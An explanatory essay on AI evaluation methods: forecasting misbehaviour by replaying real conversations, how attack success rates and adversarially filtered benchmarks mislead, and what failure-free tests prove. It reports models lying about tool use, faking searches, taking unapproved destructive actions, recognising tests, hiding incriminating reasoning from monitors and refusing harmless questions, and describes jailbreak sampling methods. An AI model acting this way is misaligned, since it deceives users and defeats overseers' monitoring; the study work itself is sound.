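OpenAI tested its models on Challenging Prompts, a set drawn from real conversations. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. For example, GPT-5.4 gave a disallowed answer to 21 percent of the harassment prompts, but a grader flagged only about 63 in 100,000 of its answers in actual use for harassment.

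To turn such scores into forecasts, Williams and colleagues fitted a formula for each of the nine categories that had Challenging Prompts:

log(actual rate) = α × log(score) + β

They estimated α and β from the scores and actual rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used them to convert GPT-5.4's score into a forecast rate. Three models are very few for estimating two unknowns. GPT-5.4 also made no errors on the prompts about non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 cases per 100,000 answers when the actual rate was 11.4. Some of the rival method's errors may therefore come from this conversion.

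The researchers also made simpler forecasts, which assumed each behaviour would be just as common in the new model as in the previous one.

### Would misbehaviour rise or fall?

The researchers first checked whether each method could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They checked nine categories in each of three new releases, for a total of 27 cases.

| Change in the actual rate | Cases | Correct with replayed conversations | Correct with Challenging Prompts |
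|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

Replay's advantage came entirely from the larger changes, which matter more to a developer. But these 13 cases are weaker evidence than the 12-to-7 score suggests. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where neither the old model nor the new one failed on any prompt, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong. Without extremism, replay was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4. Replay was right in all four and the Challenging Prompts in two, and one of the two misses was a tie on extremism.

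The other three misses were real errors. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the rate in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 answers. A model can plausibly get worse at the requests that earlier models handled badly while getting better at the more varied requests that users send.

The Challenging Prompts are also a limited stand-in for adversarial selection. OpenAI collected them from the failures of older models, and nobody in this comparison searched for weaknesses in the new ones. A red team that adapted its attacks to each new model might have predicted the changes better or worse. The study shows only that a fixed collection of old failures predicted them less accurately than a random sample of recent conversations.

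### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the actual rate was 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

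This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always much more common than others. Across GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for a forecast that nothing would change.

Six of the behaviours show how mixed the results were. All rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
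|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted that lying about tools would triple, and it did. It also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, but they became more common. The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast. A developer who trusted the forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved, but it tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

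The registered statistical test scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of cases observed. Replay scored better than assuming unchanged rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66), so the study gives no evidence that replay was better overall.

The researchers point out that many rates hardly changed, which favoured the assumption that none would. Replay had a smaller error than this assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, and for three of the nine whose rates changed less. But the first group, by definition, includes only behaviours for which the assumption is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer cannot know before release which behaviours those will be.

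Replay did better against the Challenging Prompts, outscoring them in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). It had initially led in eight (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected a programming error that had weakened the rival forecasts. They also corrected a mistyped rate for fabricated facts that had made the assumption of unchanged rates look worse. Both corrections made their own method look worse, which is a reason to trust their account, but the researchers no longer count the comparison with the Challenging Prompts as a confirmed prediction.

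### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users' requests change or because the simulation is unrealistic. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations using GPT-5.4. Any gap between the misbehavior rate in this replay and the actual rate must come from the simulation or from chance, since the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing this replay with the one based on GPT-5.2's conversations shows how much the change in requests mattered.

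The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool results are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

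This is encouraging for random sampling, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But successive versions of the same chatbot are an easy test. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would work for a model with quite new abilities, since people might use such a model very differently.

Requests also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from a longer period, and they suggest sampling the most recent ones instead.

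Evidence from later releases is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still described the method as experimental and reported that some estimates were significantly biased. By July, the simulation had improved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI had changed the method too much to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.4 remained the only release with a blind check of this kind.

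### Coding agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for coding agents because one task can involve hundreds of actions that read or change files, and a developer cannot safely let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

The measure of realism was how often an AI judge, shown a real record and a simulated one, mistook the simulated one for the real one. At first this happened only 11.6 percent of the time. It rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services.

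OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-5.6. It predicted that the new model would more often take serious actions that users had not approved, such as deleting data from cloud storage. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of GPT-5.6. This result is useful, but it covers one company's staff, and OpenAI took some of the replayed tasks from staff use of an earlier version of the same model.

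### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their anonymised conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

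*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models, and 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rate. That is accurate enough to separate common problems from very rare ones, but not to tell whether a problem has doubled. The errors were much larger for six behaviours involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools. WildChat has little of this kind of use. In about two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3 percent of the conversations were only a greeting.

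A model's private reasoning can reveal whether a false statement was deliberate, but outsiders usually cannot read it. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a much larger effect for answers that conceal uncertainty, where the error roughly tripled.

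Sheahan and Carroll also report a result that favours adversarial tests. They had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged which answers were misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

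A test built to provoke failures can rank models in almost the same order as a sample of ordinary conversations. This may be because models that behave well in everyday use also behave well under pressure. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, in which case the agreement is little evidence about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Ranking models from different companies and periods is also easier than predicting how one behaviour will change between two similar releases. Sheahan and Carroll worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, and got nearly the same ranking with o3 as the judge. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check does little to remove the worry.

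### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, as OpenAI and Apollo Research found with o3. Replay should reduce this problem because its prompts come from real users. To check, Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested for alignment, and for any mention of how someone might grade or monitor it.

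| Source of the record | Classified as a test | Remarks on being tested for alignment | Thoughts about grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across all the traditional tests, the copy classified 98.9 to 100 percent of records as tests. Many of these records contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to create a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

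These figures are strong evidence that replayed conversations look real to the model. They are weaker evidence that traditional tests give wrong answers, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. For example, almost every record from the mathematics exam was recognisable as a test, but the model's reasoning rarely mentioned grading. The scheming tests are more serious because the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test about a quarter of the time.

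Models' ability to recognize tests probably doesn't explain why the Challenging Prompts forecast less well. This experiment didn't include them, and they too came from real conversations. OpenAI says many of its traditional evaluations avoid the problem because they draw on real traffic.

GPT-5.2 was also continuing its own conversations in this experiment. A new model might notice that an older model's answers don't sound like its own, though there is little sign of this so far. GPT-5.4 remarked on being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 answers when it replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 in real use.

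The problem became more pressing with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Apollo Research, quoted in the publication Transformer, said the model recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6.

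Apollo's objection applies less to that simulation if the tasks looked real to the model. But OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and the system card also says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 to include incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitors missing more misbehaviour.

### New and very rare failures

People who favour adversarial testing value it mainly for discovering failures, and this study hardly measured discovery. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in these ChatGPT releases. It appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit found it in replayed conversations, so replay could have revealed it before release. But the researchers already knew about the problem when they ran this check. Calculator hacking was also unusually common in GPT-5.1, so finding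 it is little evidence that the audit would detect rarer misbehaviour.

The audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated that it would very probably have found any new kind occurring in more than 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations, assuming it detects every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They did not test that assumption. Even if it holds, an assistant with a million conversations a day could show an undiscovered kind of misbehaviour 29 times a day.

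OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues say a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of including even one such case is about 10 percent, and the grader would still have to recognise it. They suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for the bias, but this would not help if the failure depends on a new ability that nobody could use in the old conversations. For such failures they recommend other tests aimed at rare, severe risks.

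## What a score on adversarially chosen cases means

Testers usually report adversarial results as percentages, as they would for a random sample. For example, they might report that an attack succeeds 40 percent of the time or that a model scores 30 percent on a set of hard questions. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts showed that such a percentage can be hundreds of times higher than the failure rate in actual use. People still use these percentages to compare models or the strength of attacks, and some of those comparisons are sound.

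### When two attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* treats an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability. To define that probability, testers have to specify what counts as success and the attackers' goals, access, resources and number of tries. Two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of probability and the test measures it accurately in both cases. In practice, both systems must face the same harmful requests and the same number of tries, and the judge must be equally accurate on both systems' answers. Otherwise, it is like comparing three-year survival on an old drug with two-year survival on a new one.

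The number of attempts matters because most published rates are the share of goals achieved in at least one attempt. A tester's goal might be to get instructions for building a phishing website. If one of ten attempts works, the goal counts as a success.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 5 percent of the time to every request in a test. With one try per request, the attack success rate is 5 percent. With ten independent tries, it is

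1 − (1 − 0.05)^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40 percent, although the model hasn't changed. Readers who saw one developer's ten-try rate beside another's one-try rate could easily conclude that the first model was eight times as vulnerable.

They couldn't convert one rate into the other either, unless they knew how the successes were spread over the requests.

| Chance that one try works | Success rate with one try | Success rate with ten tries |
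|---|---|---|
| 5% for every request | 5% | 40% |
| 10% for half the requests, zero for the rest | 5% | 33% |
| 100% for one request in 20, zero for the rest | 5% | 5% |

The main example in *Comparison requires valid measurement* is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older Meta model. One method adds computer-optimised text to the request and succeeded on 31 percent of requests. The other leaves the request unchanged, samples answers under many settings, such as different temperatures, and succeeded on 89 percent. But the first method got one answer per request, while the second got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. If each try has a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 tries have a 98 percent chance of producing at least one.

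To separate the effect of the settings from that of the number of tries, the paper's own experiment drew 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20 percent except at the highest temperatures, but the rate for 49 tries rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to work on a single try, but gave more of them at least a small chance of working. This moved the model from the bottom row of the table towards the top.

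In another experiment, simply repeating each of 160 requests 50 times at a high temperature succeeded on 83 percent of them. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods reported an 88 percent success rate for the best one on the same model, also with about 50 tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of a sophisticated attack's apparent power can come from the number of tries.

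The number of tries a score should allow depends on the attacker. Someone who wants phishing instructions can keep asking, so the chance that at least one of many tries succeeds describes that threat better than the chance for a single try. Someone who plants a false article on the web may get only one chance to mislead each agent that reads it. A score that allows many tries is also realistic only if attackers can recognise a success, which is probably easier with a phishing email than with a recipe for a chemical weapon.

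### Harmless requests and uneven judges

Two tests with the same number of tries can still measure different things. The 160 requests in the jailbreak evaluation were meant to break AI companies' rules, but they included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten requests about political activities, *Comparison requires valid measurement* classes one as a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven as borderline and two as no violation. Some models answered at least 80 percent of the requests in certain categories without a jailbreak. A developer could lower that score by making its model refuse harmless questions, which would make the model less useful and no safer.

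An uneven judge can create a difference between two equally vulnerable systems. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80 percent of each system's answers. On system A, it recognises 76 percent of the real successes and wrongly flags 16 percent of the failed attacks. On system B, it recognises 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent. The measured rates are then

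A: 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46  
B: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60

So B looks clearly worse, even though the judge has the same overall accuracy on both. Something like this has happened with real models. The developers of one jailbreak found that their judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Testers can correct for the judge's errors if people grade a sample of each system's answers. They subtract the judge's false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divide by the difference between its true-positive and false-alarm rates. This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for B.

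Comparing two systems on identical attack texts isn't always fair either. If a red team refined the texts against one system, the texts will probably work better on that system, and the other may look safer than it would if the team had put the same effort into attacking it. Benchmarks built from questions that earlier models got wrong have the same problem.

### Benchmarks built from earlier models' failures

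ANLI, a 2020 test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, is a well-known early example of adversarially chosen cases. People wrote questions while a model answered them live, and had an incentive to write ones it got wrong. A platform called Dynabench later made this a continuing process. Other designers took an existing test and removed the questions that were easy for a model. Designers turned to both methods because models had begun to outscore people on the standard tests, which left little room to measure progress.

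Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied the second method in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four existing tests. They used each model in turn as the filter, then scored all 18 on the remaining questions. On the full set of MNLI, a test of the same kind as ANLI, most models scored between 80 and 90 percent. When one of the strongest models was the filter, none scored above 45 percent. Guessing would score about 33 percent.

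The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. This may partly be noise, since a few lucky guesses can reorder models that all score close to chance. But models did especially badly when they shared a base model with the filter, which noise wouldn't explain. The filtered sets also contained too many questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so some answers marked wrong may have been defensible. Smaller experiments on ANLI and a similar test gave broadly similar results, though Phang and colleagues thought there were too few such tests to draw strong conclusions.

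Many newer benchmarks filter questions with a panel of models, dropping those that too many of the models answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score and may lower it. Suppose the designers keep a question only if fewer than half of four models answer it correctly, and exactly one of the first three does. They then drop the question if the fourth model answers correctly, but keep it and count it against that model if it answers incorrectly.

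The proof applies when the benchmark scores the same answers that decided the filtering. If the model answers again, it may do better, because some of its failures were bad luck. But some of the penalty remains. On BigCodeBench, a programming test, Li found that it carried over to answers given in a different prompt format. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models in that line were also at a small disadvantage, even though they had never voted.

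Adversarial selection seems to have done limited damage to model rankings so far. A panel of models helped select the questions for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and Llama 2 models cast half the votes. The order of models on those questions changed more than chance would explain, but mainly among descendants of Llama 2 and models that scored little better than guessing. Li did not establish any reversal in rank between the panel models and unrelated ones.

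A set of collected failures can also go out of date within weeks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of 68 questions about an invented law on spacecraft wrong. It then failed all seven in each of ten further tries, so these looked like stable weaknesses. By April, under the same model name, it got only one of the 68 questions wrong.

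### The same models on harder and easier sentences

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether AI models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages. For each language, three linguists wrote sentences and tried them on five models, aiming to fool at least two. The final test used 100 of the hardest sentences per language, half of which contained an error. The score is a correlation, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing and negative values are worse.

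The best of 53 models scored 0.36, and 29 scored zero or less. Burkert and colleagues then gave five model configurations another 541 sentences from the same linguists, which had been left out of the benchmark.

| Model | 541 other sentences | Hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
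| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

The scores on the other 541 sentences show that AI can proofread, though the scores on the hardest sentences alone might suggest otherwise. But the scores on the 541 are probably too high. Each of those sentences had fooled at most one of the five panel models, so the set leans easy, just as the benchmark leans hard. Neither set is a random sample of what people write, so neither column gives the rate at which a model would miss errors in real documents.

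The benchmark score also depends heavily on how many panel models the designers required a sentence to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51 on benchmark sentences that had fooled two panel models, 0.44 on those that had fooled three and −0.03 on those that had fooled four or five. By changing the requirement, the designers could have made the same model look reasonably competent or worse than guessing.

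Guessing on this yes-or-no test would give a score of about zero. Some models scored below zero because the designers picked sentences on which several models on a panel had made the same mistake, and other models often share the tendency that caused it. Qwen 3-235B had the lowest score, −0.34, though neither it nor any other model from its company was on the panel.

Burkert and colleagues also measured how much the panel's choice of sentences lowered the scores of models from its own families. They rescored every model on the sentences that would have qualified without a given company's vote. Relative to other models, Meta's gained 0.11 points, and those from DeepSeek and xAI gained about 0.07. The xAI models in this comparison had never been on the panel, so their penalty came from a related model that had. Scores for Google's and OpenAI's models barely changed, though each company also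 had a model on the panel. The penalty is therefore hard to predict, and anyone comparing Meta's models with Google's on this test should allow for it.

### A 41-point advantage on chosen tasks

Testers can get a similar effect by choosing whole tasks instead of single questions. Simpson and colleagues wanted to show the value of a product from their company, Aethis, in which a language model extracts the facts of a case and a conventional program applies the legal rules to them. They compared the product with language models alone, using nine tasks from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions. They chose three of the tasks because these involved rules with several parts, where they expected models to do badly, and picked the other six by lottery.

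The product's biggest win over a Claude model was 41 percentage points, on a chosen task with only 27 cases. On the random tasks, Simpson and colleagues put its margin over the two Claude models at 1 to 3 points. Their figures for single tasks range from a 1.8-point loss to a 7.1-point win, so pooling the cases gives a steadier comparison.

| Product's advantage over | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
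|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 points | 0.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8 points | 1.5 points |

Neither difference on the random tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.24 for Sonnet and 0.053 for Opus). The type of task probably explains much of the drop, since most of the random tasks asked for a simple classification and left the rule-applying program little to do. But the company had also seen all the test cases for the three chosen tasks while adjusting the product, whereas it held back half of the cases for the random tasks. This may explain some of the larger advantage on the chosen tasks.

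A third model, GPT-5.4, did far worse than the product on most of the random tasks, mainly because of the prompt. On one task about contract clauses, it answered "yes" to 304 of 308 questions when the prompt included worked examples. Without the examples, its accuracy on the held-out cases rose from 54 to 93 percent. So the largest gaps on the random tasks are poor evidence about legal reasoning, and random selection did not prevent them.

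The result on the chosen tasks is still useful to an insurer or law firm whose work consists of applying rules like these, but it would be misleading as a claim about legal questions in general. Simpson and colleagues deserve credit for running the random tasks and publishing the smaller figures, since readers could not have worked out the difference from the chosen tasks alone.

### What hard sets do well

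Hard sets can separate models that look alike on easier ones. On the 541 easier sentences in M-GATE, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 all scored between 0.89 and 0.91, too close to rank. On the hardest sentences they scored 0.36, 0.30 and 0.18. A developer checking whether the next version handles difficult grammar better will learn much more from the hard set.

Adversarially chosen cases can also expose weaknesses that a high average conceals. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Each question had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four tries, and at least three of four people had to solve it. The researchers then wrote variants of each question by changing details such as names or layout, and kept only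 those that also made some model fail. This left 136 families of four questions each.

The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then asked how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each of its four questions. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

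Some decline is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread evenly over all the questions, its single-try score of 97.8 percent would have given a family score of about 70 percent (0.978^16). Its actual family score was 92.4 percent, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Allowing four tries at each question and counting any success raised its single-try score only to 97.9 percent, so its failures are closer to small failure pockets than to random slips. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

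The pockets were also narrow. When one of the 12 best models failed in a family, it usually had trouble with only one of the four versions and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who tried only one version of each question would have missed most of these weaknesses. Models from different companies often failed on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, while the other three versions caused few errors. Finding a weakness that many models share is useful even if nobody knows how often users would run into it.

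Kelly and colleagues say they chose the questions to expose blind spots, so the 86 percent does not estimate how reliably these models answer everyday questions. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the collection ended, so the filter could not have targeted them directly, but many belong to the same families as the models used for filtering. The filter also let in some questions that models rarely get wrong. A question qualified if at least one of the five filtering models' 20 answers was wrong, so a question that each model failed one time in 20 had a 64 percent chance of qualifying.

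There is no human score to compare with the 86 percent either. People answered only the original questions, once each, without a calculator or other tools, and got 90.8 percent of them right. If errors were independent, a person with that success rate would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21 percent of the time.

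## What a test that finds no failures proves

Developers cite tests that find no failures as evidence that a model is safe, but what these results prove depends on how the testers chose the cases. A random sample with no failures puts an upper limit on how often the system fails in use. Red-teaming provides no such limit, and finding no failures that way is reassuring only if the red team would probably have found a fault if there were one.

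### The rule of three

If a system fails on a share θ of inputs, the chance that n independent random cases all pass is (1 − θ)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05  
θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in a medical journal. For 520 prompts with no failures, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests, the limit is 0.57 percent, or one failure in 174. A system with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95 percent of tests of this size. The probability that the true rate is below the limit need not be 95 percent, because it also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

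Suppose reviewers had found no failures, instead of 12, in the billing company's 4,000 conversations. The upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.075 percent, so the assistant could still be failing up to 75 times in a month of 100,000 conversations.

Even that limit assumes that the conversations are independent and the judge is perfect. If the 4,000 conversations came from 400 customers, and each customer's ten conversations always passed or failed together, the sample would count as only 400 independent cases and the limit would be ten times as high. Kaur points out that any clustering makes a clean result more likely at a given failure rate, so the simple formula sets the limit too low. A judge who misses one failure in five raises the limit to 3/(0.8 × 4,000), or 0.094 percent. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, a clean result sets no limit on how often that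 kind occurs.

The 0.57 percent limit on failures also applies only to requests worded like AdvBench's. Kaur's comparison with real chatbot queries showed that AdvBench's prompts do not resemble ordinary use, and nobody knows how closely they resemble real attacks. Adding HarmBench would not make the test a sample of ordinary use either. On some measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real queries.

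### Failure rates too low to demonstrate

Designers of aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have often aimed for a failure probability as low as one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to check this by testing. A system that only just met the target would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. By the rule of three, a failure-free test would have to last about three times as long as these average waits to show with 95 percent confidence that the system met the target.

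Some engineers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which use the record of past repairs to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. One program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

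Another hope was to use redundant programs. If three separately written programs each fail once in 10,000 hours, a system that follows the majority should fail only about three times in 100 million hours. This holds only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. The same problem arises when an AI developer multiplies a model's failure rate by the share of failures that a safety filter misses. The product may be much too low, because an odd request that confuses the model may confuse the filter too.

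Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. Language models partly fit, because developers can run many copies at once. Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to one of their prompts. If none had been a failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate for that prompt below six in 100 million.

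But establishing a limit that low requires an equally reliable way to judge outputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, made this point about ordinary software. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging outputs had become more important than the number of tests. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. That limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

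### What earlier evidence can add

Besides test results, engineers judge a system by how it was built and how well similar systems have worked. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics, in which a test result updates an earlier belief, to ask how much this background knowledge can help.

They began with an observer who has no particular opinion and treats every possible failure rate as equally plausible. After t0 hours without a failure, the chance that the system runs for another t hours without one is

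t0/(t0 + t)

So a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. By the same formula, if the assistant gets through 10,000 test conversations without a failure, it has about a 1 percent chance of getting through its first day of a million conversations without one.

Littlewood and Strigini thought this starting point unrealistic, since engineers usually have some grounds for an opinion. They therefore considered an engineer who wants to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that a system has a 50 percent chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples, the engineer must have put that chance at 46 percent before the test. The test raised it by only four points, so nearly all the confidence came from the earlier belief.

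A good record with similar products can partly justify believing that a product has an extremely low failure rate, but Littlewood and Strigini found that adding such a record to a test with no failures did not dramatically increase the confidence one could justify. They suggested designing the product's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on such a low rate. British nuclear guidance at the time, for example, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The record of an AI model's earlier versions is probably useful evidence about familiar tasks but much weaker evidence about abilities those versions lacked.

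### When a clean benchmark outweighs one failure

A benchmark that finds no failures can still be strong evidence against more common failures. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security firm APIsec, calculated how strong that evidence is, using algebra simple enough to check by hand.

Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the system fails at some rate p, and that it fails only half as often. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the test result under the worse hypothesis divided by its probability under the better one. For n clean prompts it is

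[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

With 520 prompts and p at 1 percent, the likelihood ratio is about 1/14. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should now think the one with the lower failure rate is about 14 times as likely as the other. Kaur expresses such ratios in bits, where each bit doubles or halves the odds, so this result provides about 3.8 bits of evidence.

If one of the 520 prompts produces a failure instead, the evidence shifts one bit towards the worse hypothesis, because a failure is twice as likely under that hypothesis.

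| Worse hypothesis: system fails | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 | 3.78 bits for the better hypothesis | 2.77 bits for the better hypothesis |
| 1 time in 200 | 1.88 bits for the better hypothesis | 0.88 bits for the better hypothesis |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 0.38 bits for the better hypothesis | 0.63 bits for the worse hypothesis |
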